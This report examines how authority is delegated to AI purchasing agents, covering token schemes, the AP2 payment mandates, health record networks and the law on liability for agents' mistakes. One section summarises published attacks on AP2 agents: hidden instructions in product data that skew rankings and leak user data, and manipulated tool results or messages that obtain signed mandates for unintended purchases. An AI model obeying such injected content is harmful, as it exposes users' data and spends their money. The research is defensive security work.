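The carrier's truck needs a slot in the hospital's loading dock calendar. The hospital can let the distributor's agent book one, and the distributor's agent can pass that permission to the carrier's agent. The hospital doesn't delegate the sale, because the distributor sells its own goods and pays the carrier with its own money.

| Grant | Permitted actions | Expires after |
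|---|---|---|
| Hospital to distributor's agent | View free slots and book up to three for this order | 14 days |
| Distributor to carrier's agent | Book one slot for this order | 5 days |
| Carrier to driver's app | Show the booking at the gate | 1 day |

Each holder should pass on no more permission than it received, and normally less. If someone manipulates the carrier's agent, the hospital then risks one bad booking rather than its whole calendar. The strictest limit in the chain should apply. If the distributor mistakenly gave the carrier 30 days, the hospital's limit of 14 should still hold. Only the hospital's calendar can enforce that, and only if it can trace the carrier's permission to the grant it came from.

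Token exchange lets a server narrow an agent's authority but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the server that issues the new token decides how much authority to include. It is also harder to use between firms than within one. The hospital has no reason to let its calendar accept tokens from the distributor's server, so the distributor's agent would have to ask the hospital's server for a token that identifies the carrier's agent. That server would then have to recognize an agent from a company the hospital has no contract with.

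In 2014 a group of researchers, mostly at Google, described a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. They called it a macaroon. The hospital's server uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's identifier. To add a restriction such as "one slot only", the distributor's agent computes a new code from the old code and the text of the restriction:

- code₀ = H(secret key, identifier)
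- code₁ = H(code₀, "one slot only")

Here H is a keyed hash, a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The distributor's agent passes on the restriction and code₁ but keeps code₀ to itself. The carrier's agent can't recover code₀, so it can't remove the restriction, though it can add more. The hospital's server, which has the secret key, repeats the calculation to check the result. The method prevents agents from widening the permissions they receive, even when their firms have never met, but it doesn't record who added each restriction.

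### Where the record of the chain can be lost

If a truck arrives at the wrong time, the hospital will want to trace the booking from the carrier's agent to the distributor's agent and back to its own grant, but it may be unable to do so even if every token is valid.

One cause is a shared token. If the distributor's agent gives the carrier its own token to save time, the calendar's log attributes the carrier's booking to the distributor. MCP forbids a server to forward the token it received to another service, partly because forwarding it spoils the audit trail, the records used to reconstruct what happened. Impersonation tokens leave a similar gap in those records.

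The boundary between firms is another weak point. The distributor's server may issue its own token that identifies the carrier's agent as acting for the distributor, without mentioning the hospital. Only the distributor's logs then link that token to the hospital's grant, and the distributor may delete the logs or decline to share them.

Token exchange can record the history in the token by nesting each earlier actor inside the current one. But under the standard, services are supposed to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A service that discards the history therefore still works correctly, and its owner may not notice the loss until a dispute. A2A doesn't fix this, because agents get their credentials outside the protocol and the distributor's agent needn't mention the carrier.

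### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Payments need stronger evidence, because a shop, a bank and a card network may all have to rely on the same permission. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkeys. AP2 represents permission as a mandate, a signed record of what a principal allowed an agent to buy or pay.

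AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the seller and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Each comes in an open form, which sets limits before the agent shops, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase.

| | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Allowed sellers, items and quantities | The seller's signed statement of the purchase, and its hash |
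| Payment mandate | Allowed payees, payment methods and dates, a price range and a total budget | The payee, exact amount and payment method, and the same hash |

The seller first signs a statement of what it is selling and at what price. Both closed mandates contain a hash of that statement, so a thief can't attach the payment approval to a different purchase.

Who signs depends on whether the user is present. In the direct mode, the user sees and approves the final purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code and no language model. In the autonomous mode, the user approves the open mandates, which contain the agent's public key, in advance. When the agent later finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its private key, and the seller and payment companies use ordinary code to check them against the user's limits.

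A valid set of mandates proves that a trusted key approved certain limits, that the agent named in them approved this purchase, that the purchase fits the limits, and that the seller offered those terms. It doesn't always prove that the user signed anything, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf if the seller trusts that company. The seller then relies on the company's claim that the user agreed.

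A mandate also cannot prove that its limits express what the user wanted. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker and try to cap the damage it can do. How well this protects the user therefore depends on the limits the user approved.

### Writing the hospital's limit as a mandate

For a single order, AP2 would have prevented the hospital's mistake. If the buyer had approved 40 of item INF-200 for no more than $3,800, which leaves room for delivery, the distributor's $36,000 checkout would have failed the price check. It might still have passed the quantity check, because the list of allowed items has no field for a unit. If the distributor used the same item number for boxes and cases, 40 cases would count as 40.

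A standing permission is harder to write. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the "monthly" setting controls how often the agent may pay, so the agent could pay only once a month. The budget is a total for the mandate's whole life and doesn't reset each month. To cap spending at $40,000 a month, the hospital would need a new mandate every month with payments on demand, a $40,000 budget and that month's dates. The $36,000 invoice would still pass. The hospital also can't approve 400 boxes in total and let the agent order them as needed, because AP2's list of items can't yet be split across several purchases.

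Somebody also has to keep the running total. If the mandate allows payment methods from two providers that don't share their totals, each could approve $40,000.

The documentation is ambiguous about the unit for amounts of money. It defines the amounts in closed payment mandates and price ranges as cents, but the sample price range has a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. The definition of the budget doesn't specify a unit, and its sample is 1000.00. If a hospital writes a $40,000 budget as 40000, a payment company that counts in cents would stop the agent at $400. If the hospital writes it as 4000000, a company that counts in dollars would let the agent spend $4 million. FIDO's working groups can still fix this, since the protocol is only at version 0.2.

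The "intent mandate" in AP2 version 0.1 could include the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language. A buyer who read "40 cases" there might have caught the error, but software couldn't reliably compare that sentence with an invoice. Version 0.2 relies on limits that software can check, although the agent must still repeat its understanding to the user before the user approves them. A trade body could also define a new limit, such as boxes per month, by publishing its fields and the method for checking it. If a seller can't tell whether a purchase satisfies a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to decide. This is safer than ignoring unfamiliar extensions, as A2A usually does.

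AP2 doesn't yet cover a chain of agents. Its specification acknowledges that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but leaves the method for later.

### The Agentic Commerce and Universal Commerce Protocols

AP2 covers permission to buy, so it needs another protocol for browsing a catalog and filling a cart. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, places the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol at that checkout stage.

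OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. The customer confirms a purchase in the chat, and the chat application obtains a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The shop decides whether to accept the order and remains the seller. In the protocol's original form, the shop gets no record signed by the customer.

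Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers. A shop lists the functions it supports in a profile published at a fixed path on its website. AP2's mandates are optional, and under UCP's *AP2 Mandates* they apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform list them. In that case, the platform has to produce both kinds of mandate. Otherwise, an agent could buy through UCP without a mandate, so a hospital that wants one has to check the distributor's profile first.

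EMVCo, the technical body that the major card networks jointly own, is developing a way for shops, banks and networks to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Shops, banks and networks don't routinely share this information today.

### Published tests of mandates

Researchers have attacked AP2 mostly by changing what the agent reads, without altering the signatures. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that followed AP2's direct mode by feeding it hidden instructions, which changed how it ranked products and made it leak user data, even though the protocol protected the mandates. Lan and colleagues instead found that in version 0.1, someone could reuse a mandate or attach it to another transaction without detection. Version 0.2 added defenses against reuse.

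Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, tested version 0.2. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own, covering five ways of arranging the agents and tools. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one arrangement, and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight. An attacker who manipulated product data, tool results or messages between agents could get a correctly signed mandate for a purchase the user hadn't intended. Because the researchers built the system they attacked, the tests show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real shop.

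Aviv and colleagues also cite a comparison by Hu and Rong, who found that no agent commerce protocol fully ensures both sound authorization and accountability for the final payment. The title of a later paper on AP2, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), summarizes the remaining problem well.

### Self-declared purpose in health record networks

American health record networks have relied for years on permissions that nobody proves. When a patient arrives at an emergency room, the hospital's software can request records from hospitals across the country. Many networks follow common rules from Carequality, a nonprofit framework that connects them. Federal privacy law lets care providers share records for treatment without the patient's signature. Carequality's rules require members to answer requests for treatment but let them decline requests for most other purposes.

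Each request includes a code for its purpose. The hospital that holds the records can authenticate the network a request came through, but it usually can't check whether the requester is treating the patient, so it answers based on the requester's own statement. This is sensible in emergencies, because a doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for a clerk in another state to investigate.

The arrangement became riskier as the chains grew longer. A clinic might use a software company that buys network access from an intermediary. The hospital then relies on the intermediary to vet the software company, and on the software company to vet the clinic. This resembles an AP2 mandate signed by the agent's provider, except that the code for treatment has no limits attached.

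The first big dispute involved Particle Health, which sells companies access to records through these networks. In March 2024 the record vendor Epic stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers. Epic alleged that they had claimed to provide treatment while using records for other purposes, and that one of them helped lawyers find people who might join lawsuits. Particle disputed the allegations and objected that Epic had cut off customers on its own judgment.

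That September Particle sued Epic in a federal court in New York. Epic sells software that gives health insurers access to patient records, and Particle argued that it used its control of those records to keep rivals out of that market. Epic rejected the claims. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of them but let the main antitrust claims continue, which means that Particle's allegations would amount to a violation if true. In December 2025 Texas's attorney general also sued Epic, accusing it of using its control of records to shut out competitors.

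In January 2026 Epic and several health care organizations sued Health Gorilla, which is another intermediary, and companies that had obtained records through it. The complaint alleges that these companies posed as care providers, took almost 300,000 patients' records and offered some of them to lawyers looking for clients. It accuses Health Gorilla of giving them access. Health Gorilla denies the allegations.

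In the same suit, Epic had accused SelfRx, which helps people manage chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. In June, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported that Epic had dropped those claims and that SelfRx said it didn't know who took the records. If SelfRx is right, someone used its name without its knowledge, and the hospitals that answered the requests couldn't have known. As of June, the claims against Health Gorilla had not reached trial.

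Epic can be right that some requesters lied even if Particle is right that a competitor shouldn't decide who gets records. Stricter checks would also block some genuine requests. Suppose 1% of a million requests falsely claim to be for treatment, and a screening method blocks 90% of the false requests and 2% of the genuine ones. It would stop 9,000 false requests and 19,800 genuine ones. A record vendor that blocks genuine requests may also break the law against information blocking. A vendor that sells a competing product gains from some of those mistakes, while an intermediary that earns fees from each customer gains from letting false requests through.

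Requesters could attach evidence to their requests, such as an appointment record or a permission signed by the patient. The signed permission would be the closest equivalent to a mandate. Unconscious patients can't sign, so the networks would still need an exception for emergencies, perhaps with a review afterward. Unusual patterns of requests can also reveal misuse, though usually only after the records have been sent.

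### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

In the record disputes, hospitals had to answer requests whose purpose they couldn't verify. Online shops face a different conflict when a customer has given an agent permission but the shop doesn't want it there. The most important American case on this so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and under a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's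 authorization, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. On that view, customers' consent did not authorize the assistant to use their accounts when Amazon had refused.

The court had a precedent for this. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, whose service collected people's social media contacts in one place. Facebook users had let the company use their accounts, but the appeals court held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

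On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity, holding that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*). The decision depended on how the software, Comet, works. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate but never contact Amazon's servers directly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

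The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, so Amazon couldn't use the hacking laws to exclude it. The court therefore didn't decide that a customer's permission overrides a platform's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that no appeals court had faced the question before and that the ruling is limited to the facts presented. The ruling also concerns only the preliminary injunction, so the case went back to the district court.

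Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Rijo points out that Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, and that a customer who accepts those terms and then sends an agent in violation of them may be breaking a contract.

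The ruling may not protect the hospital's purchasing agent if the agent runs on its supplier's servers and those servers contact the distributor's website directly, because its position then looks more like that of Power Ventures. It would look more like Comet if it ran in a browser on the buyer's computer. The hospital's permission and the order could be identical in both cases, so where the software runs is a poor test of whether the distributor agreed to deal with it. A distributor and a regular customer can avoid the question by stating in their contract which agents may order, through which connection and up to what amount.

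## Liability for what an agent did

The same contract can settle in advance who pays when a permitted agent gets an order wrong. Such an error raises three separate questions: whose act the order was, who must bear the loss, and what each side can prove. The firm whose act it was may not be the one that bears the loss, just as an insurer pays for a fire it did not cause. A firm with a good claim may still recover nothing if it kept no records.

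In the hospital example, the order was the hospital's act because its agent sent it, and shipping 40 cases was the distributor's act. The loss is $32,400, the price of the 360 surplus boxes. The distributor's computers probably hold the evidence of how its agent read the order, so a rule that made the distributor pay for misreadings but required the hospital to prove them would rarely help the hospital.

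### Trading partner agreements

Firms that moved from paper orders to EDI worried that a court might not accept a computer message as a written order. In 1990 the American Bar Association published a model trading partner agreement in which both firms promised not to contest a contract on that ground. The model also assigned several kinds of loss:

- An order creates no obligation until the receiver can open it on the computer the firms have chosen, so the sender bears the risk that it goes missing on the way.
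- If a message arrives garbled, the receiver must promptly tell the sender, provided it can identify the sender. Otherwise the sender's record of the contents prevails.
- Each firm answers for the mistakes of the network company that carries its messages. If both use the same company, the sender does.
- Neither firm can claim for knock-on losses, such as operations that a hospital has to cancel.

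The clause on garbled messages puts the loss on the receiver because only the receiver can see the damage. It wouldn't cover the hospital's order, which was legible but had no unit. But two firms could extend the clause to missing facts. A distributor that received an order with no unit and didn't ask for one would then have to accept the hospital's record, which says boxes, so it would have a reason to make its agent ask.

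The clause on network companies carries over to agents more directly. The distributor has no contract with the company that supplies the hospital's agent, so it seeks payment from the hospital, which then tries to recover the money from the agent's supplier. The distributor doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the catalog.

### HIPAA duties in a chain of contractors

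HIPAA's privacy and security rules cover longer chains of companies. A hospital that gives patient records to a billing company must have a contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits what the company may do with them and requires it to report breaches. If the billing company hires a data center, it must put the same restrictions in its contract with the data center, and the hospital doesn't need a separate contract with the data center.

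At first, the government could fine a hospital for breaking HIPAA's rules, but not a billing company the hospital had hired. The HITECH Act made contractors directly liable in 2009, and a 2013 rule extended this liability to their subcontractors. The hospital can still be liable for what a contractor does if the contractor is legally its agent, which depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to direct the work.

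Whether a contractor is a legal agent also affects deadlines. A hospital has at most 60 days after discovering a breach to notify patients. Suppose its billing company discovers a breach on 1 March and reports it to the hospital on 20 April. If the billing company is the hospital's legal agent, the hospital's 60 days began on 1 March and it has ten left. If not, the 60 days begin on 20 April.

HIPAA does a better job of assigning duties than of settling who pays for losses. Patients can't sue under it, and a hospital that wants its contractor to cover the cost of a breach has to negotiate for that. The chain of contracts would still suit the loading dock example, because the hospital could require the distributor to hold the carrier to the same limits and duty to report mistakes. But an agent that picks a carrier in seconds can't wait for two firms to negotiate a contract, so it could choose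 only among carriers that had already signed one.

### Bank transfers under an agreed security procedure

In the United States, transfers between businesses are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a bank and its customer can agree beforehand on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honor the payment order even if nobody at the customer authorized it. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the thief didn't get in through its own staff or systems.

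Two cases show how a bank's security procedure affects who bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer. In 2009 thieves took $588,851 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine, and its bank recovered $243,406. The bank's system had flagged the transfers as high risk, but no one reviewed the warnings. The bank also asked its security questions on nearly every transfer, which gave password-stealing software more chances to record the answers. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. In 2010 thieves sent $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm, to Cyprus. Choice's bank had offered a procedure that required two employees to approve each transfer, but Choice had turned it down in writing. Another appeals court left the loss with Choice in 2014.

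Article 4A also covers honest mistakes, which makes it a closer model for the hospital. Suppose a firm and its bank agree on a procedure for catching errors, such as a phone call before any transfer above $10,000. The firm then types $100,000 when it means $10,000, and the bank doesn't call. If the firm followed its side of the procedure and the call would have caught the error, the firm doesn't owe the extra $90,000, and the bank bears the loss.

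### Chip cards: did a loss rule spread a security standard?

Under card-network rules, when a cardholder disputes a charge, the issuing bank usually credits the cardholder and claims the money from the acquirer, the company that processes the shop's card sales. The acquirer takes it from the shop, which can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. Each dispute falls under a numbered reason, such as fraud or goods that don't match their description, and the reason determines which evidence counts.

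Until 2015, American issuing banks usually bore the loss when a thief copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the counterfeit in a shop. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for each sale, but only if the shop's terminal reads chips. From 1 October 2015, the card networks put the loss on whichever side had not upgraded. The shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only the stripe, while the bank still paid if both or neither had upgraded.

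Visa counted 392,000 American store locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. Between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit fraud on its cards fell by 87% at stores that had upgraded and by 62% across all stores.

Shops had other reasons besides the rule to buy chip terminals. Intruders stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, and banks were already mailing out chip cards. Fuel stations provide a rough comparison for judging the rule's effect. Because pumps are expensive to replace, the card networks gave stations until October 2017 and then postponed the date twice, to April 2021. Many stations kept pumps that read only stripes in the meantime, while shops with the 2015 deadline were buying terminals. The loss rule therefore probably caused much of the shops' switch to chip terminals, though the price of a pump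 also explains some of the stations' delay.

The rule had less force where fraud was rare. If a terminal cost $200 a year, a shop that lost $400 a year to counterfeit cards would upgrade, but a café that lost $50 wouldn't. Some shops wanted to comply and couldn't. A Florida grocery sued the networks in 2016, saying it had bought chip terminals but had to bear the losses while it waited for the networks to certify them.

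Fraud also moved to sales where no terminal reads the card. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), the Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by $0.4 billion. Online retail sales grew by about 15% that year, and if remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $3.9 billion. The actual figure was $0.66 billion higher, which is close to the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud and consistent with thieves switching to remote fraud. Card numbers stolen in earlier breaches could also account for part of the increase. After Britain's own liability shift in 2005, remote card fraud there more than doubled in four years.

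The 2015 rule depended on whether a terminal read chips, which anyone could check. An equivalent for agents might hold a seller liable only if it hadn't verified a signed mandate. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, reports that no such rule exists yet. If the networks create one, forged approvals should become rarer, and losses will probably move to purchases that users approved without understanding them.

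### Contracts made by software

Payment rules decide who gets the money back. The hospital's debt of $36,000 is a question of contract law, and American law accepted contracts between machines before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody at either firm saw the terms or knew what the agents did.

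The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act assumes that a program will stay within its programming. But its commentary notes that agents might one day have "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts room to adapt. The act has no special rule for a purchase that the agent's owner did not expect.

The act covers some errors. If two firms agree on a procedure for detecting errors, and one follows it while the other doesn't, the firm that followed it can undo an error that the procedure would have caught. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a firm's software can also undo it if the software gave no chance to correct it. The hospital can't use this second rule, because its agent made the order and the rule protects only individuals. For all other errors, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

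Under that law, a court would ask what each side had reason to know about the other's meaning. If the hospital meant boxes and the distributor meant cases, and neither had reason to know what the other meant, they may have no contract, and the hospital could send the goods back. If only the distributor had reason to know, because the hospital had bought 40 boxes every month for years, the hospital's meaning prevails. But the distributor sent a confirmation with a $36,000 total, which gave the hospital reason to know that the distributor meant cases.

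Such questions are hard to apply to software, because a program has no knowledge in the ordinary sense. A Singapore court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold at about 250 times the market price, using a fallback price that its programmer had set for times without market data. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether the firm had known of the mistake, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. That approach works for a program that always does the same thing, but an AI agent's supplier does not decide in advance how the agent will read "40".

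The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) proposed a more direct answer in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. As between the parties, an automated system's actions are attributed to whoever the parties agreed on, or otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would protect the hospital against a distributor that knows the hospital's usual orders, but probably not against one that has never dealt with it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

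In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death, and it answered that a traveler could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy allowed no such refunds. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

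The case supports the view that a firm can't disown what its agent tells outsiders, but it is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Although people often cite it as settling liability for AI agents, the chatbot only gave information to a customer, so the case doesn't decide whether a firm has to pay for goods that its own agent bought by mistake.

### Visa's and American Express's rules for agent purchases

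The *Visa Core Rules and Visa Product and Service Rules* have included a framework for agents since April 2026, and *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) gives the date as 18 April. Rule 4.1.23.10 in the edition of 24 October makes the cardholder responsible for any action that a registered agent provider takes, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). The web-agent company TinyFish quotes the rule's wording as "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

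The provider must also check the cardholder's identity, buy only within criteria that the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can expel a provider. But the rules don't specify what happens when an agent breaks the cardholder's criteria, so the cardholder is responsible even though the provider is at fault. They also include no procedure for disputes over agents. Visa says the rulebook governs the financial institutions that take part in its system, so the rule applies to the hospital only through the hospital's card agreement with its bank.

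In practice, a disputed agent purchase goes through the ordinary process. Chargeflow, which sells help with disputes to online shops, sets out the likely results:

| Purchase | Who bears the loss unless someone proves otherwise |
|---|---|
| A verified agent pays with a network token, and the cardholder reports fraud | Usually the issuing bank |
| An agent types in card details, and the cardholder reports fraud | The shop |
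| The cardholder accepts that the agent acted, but the item, quantity or price is wrong | The shop |
| An agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to an ordinary one | Whoever paid |

The third row describes the hospital's situation, and it seems to conflict with Visa's rule. The cardholder is responsible for what the agent does, yet the shop has to show that the order matched the instructions and the listing. Suresh also says there is no clear answer when a shopper claims that an agent misunderstood.

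American Express went further toward covering agents' mistakes. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would protect customers from erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describe this protection as still to come. It applies to American Express credit cards issued in the United States. The agent must send the company a purchase instruction that the cardholder has authenticated, and the purchase must depart from that instruction. Before claiming, the cardholder must try to return the goods. The company may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

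A $36,000 charge would be easy to recognize as an error if the instruction was to buy 40 boxes of INF-200 for no more than $3,800, but it might not qualify as one if the instruction was to "restock infusion sets at the best price." The terms leave open whether American Express, the provider or the shop ends up paying, and Suresh notes that the cover doesn't settle what the shop has to absorb.

Providers have mostly avoided taking on the risk themselves. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, and Chargeflow reports that under its terms, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. The wallet asks the user to approve each purchase, and asks again if the price, items or delivery details change. A user who has approved an order of 400 boxes for $36,000 has less reason to blame the agent for it.

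### American law on payments by agents

US federal law protects consumers from unauthorized payments, but mostly treats a purchase by someone's own agent as authorized. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, consumers who give an agent their credentials are generally liable for what it does, even when it exceeds its instructions. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, the test is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this test is broad enough that it arguably covers an agent that overstepped. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, where Regulation E may offer no remedy because the consumer authorized the agent. No regulator has yet applied either rule to an AI agent.

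Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin points out that the shop then usually bears the loss, and that people who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to describe it as a delivery problem. This consumer protection wouldn't help the hospital. No one has an equivalent protection for stablecoin payments that settle directly between digital wallets.

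Banks are writing into their terms that customers are responsible for what their AI agents do. Under an agreement that took effect on 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a customer's outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you" (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes major banks as making customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. That may overstate the effect of the new terms. Federal law voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but Regulation E, which implements the act, already gives consumers little protection from an agent they have given access to their accounts.

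*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, agrees that consumers may have to pay for costly mistakes by their agents. It also credits the 1978 limits on consumers' liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. The association expects no quick change in the law and suggests private network rules that would bind developers, shops and banks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies have excluded agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

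No statute settles a dispute between a user and the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case from what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Following Visa's rules doesn't protect a provider from a customer who sues it for exceeding its authority.

### European and British law

In the European Union and Britain, a bank can't treat a payment as authorized based only on a record that someone used the customer's card or login. Banks can contract out of this rule with business customers, so it may not protect a hospital. According to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, both jurisdictions also require strong authentication, normally two proofs such as a phone and a fingerprint, and neither set of rules explicitly provides for payments that software initiates.

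The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, including software. It compensates people for injury, damage to private property and lost data, so it would not cover a hospital's surplus of tubing. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Freshfields finds no British guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds its limits, and suggests that regulators might copy the rule for customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The customer's bank must reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half. That rule gives both banks a reason to look for fraud, but an agent's misreading involves no fraudster, and the receiving bank would have no more reason to notice it than the hospital's own bank.

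### Who bears the hospital's $32,400

The monthly limit didn't protect the hospital. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes the same gap in corporate cards, where a purchase can be within the limit even though the company didn't authorize it. The hospital's position therefore depends mostly on its contracts, and three possible versions of them lead to three different results.

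Under the first contract, the hospital is liable for every order that carries its agent's signature, and the distributor's confirmation becomes final unless the hospital objects within one business day. The agent filed the $36,000 confirmation without objecting, so the hospital owes the full amount.

The second contract also requires the distributor to hold any order above twice the hospital's monthly average and phone the buyer. The average is 40 boxes. The distributor's agent read the order as 400 and shipped it without a call, so the hospital pays $3,600 and the distributor collects the surplus at its own expense. If the distributor had called and the buyer had approved the order without checking it, the loss would have gone back to the hospital.

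In the third version, the hospital has signed the first contract with the distributor and a separate one with its agent's supplier. The supplier covers losses from orders that differ from the recorded instruction, up to three months' fees, or $12,500 if the fees are $50,000 a year.

| Contract | Hospital | Distributor | Agent's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital answers for its agent | $32,400 | $0 | $0 |
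| Distributor must hold large orders | $0 | $32,400 | $0 |
| Supplier covers errors up to $12,500 | $19,900 | $0 | $12,500 |

The supplier will pay only if the hospital can show that the agent made an error. The agent made one if the buyer's recorded instruction was "40 boxes" and the agent dropped the unit. If the buyer wrote "40", the agent passed on what it received, and the hospital pays the whole $32,400.

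The hospital's loss depends on what happens to the surplus tubing. The hospital uses 40 boxes a month, so the surplus would last nine months. If the tubing doesn't expire first, the mistake costs the hospital mainly storage and tied-up money. The distributor could also take the boxes back and sell them to someone else. If it charged a 15% return fee, the hospital's loss would fall from $32,400 to $4,860. A right of return can therefore matter more to the hospital than the wording on fault.

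### Where to place the loss

The rule for who bears a loss also affects how many mistakes happen. Suppose the distributor gets 6,000 agent orders a year from 200 hospitals, and six of them go wrong at a cost of $5,000 each, for a total of $30,000, or $150 per hospital. Holding unusually large orders would cost the distributor $3,000 a year and catch five of the six errors. A hospital that built its own check would spend $500. If the hospitals bear the losses, none will spend $500 to avoid an average loss of $150, and the distributor has little reason to check orders. If the distributor bears them, it will install the check, and the total cost will fall to $8,000, which is $3,000 for the check plus $5,000 for the remaining error.

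Visa and Wells Fargo put much of the loss on the principal. The principal chose the agent, set its limits and saves the labor. A seller can also rely on the agent's order as it would on an employee's. But the principal can't inspect or repair the model. If customers always pay for its errors, the provider loses money only when they leave, and errors are too rare for one customer to compare providers well. This is a bigger problem for a shopper than for a hospital, which can negotiate with the provider.

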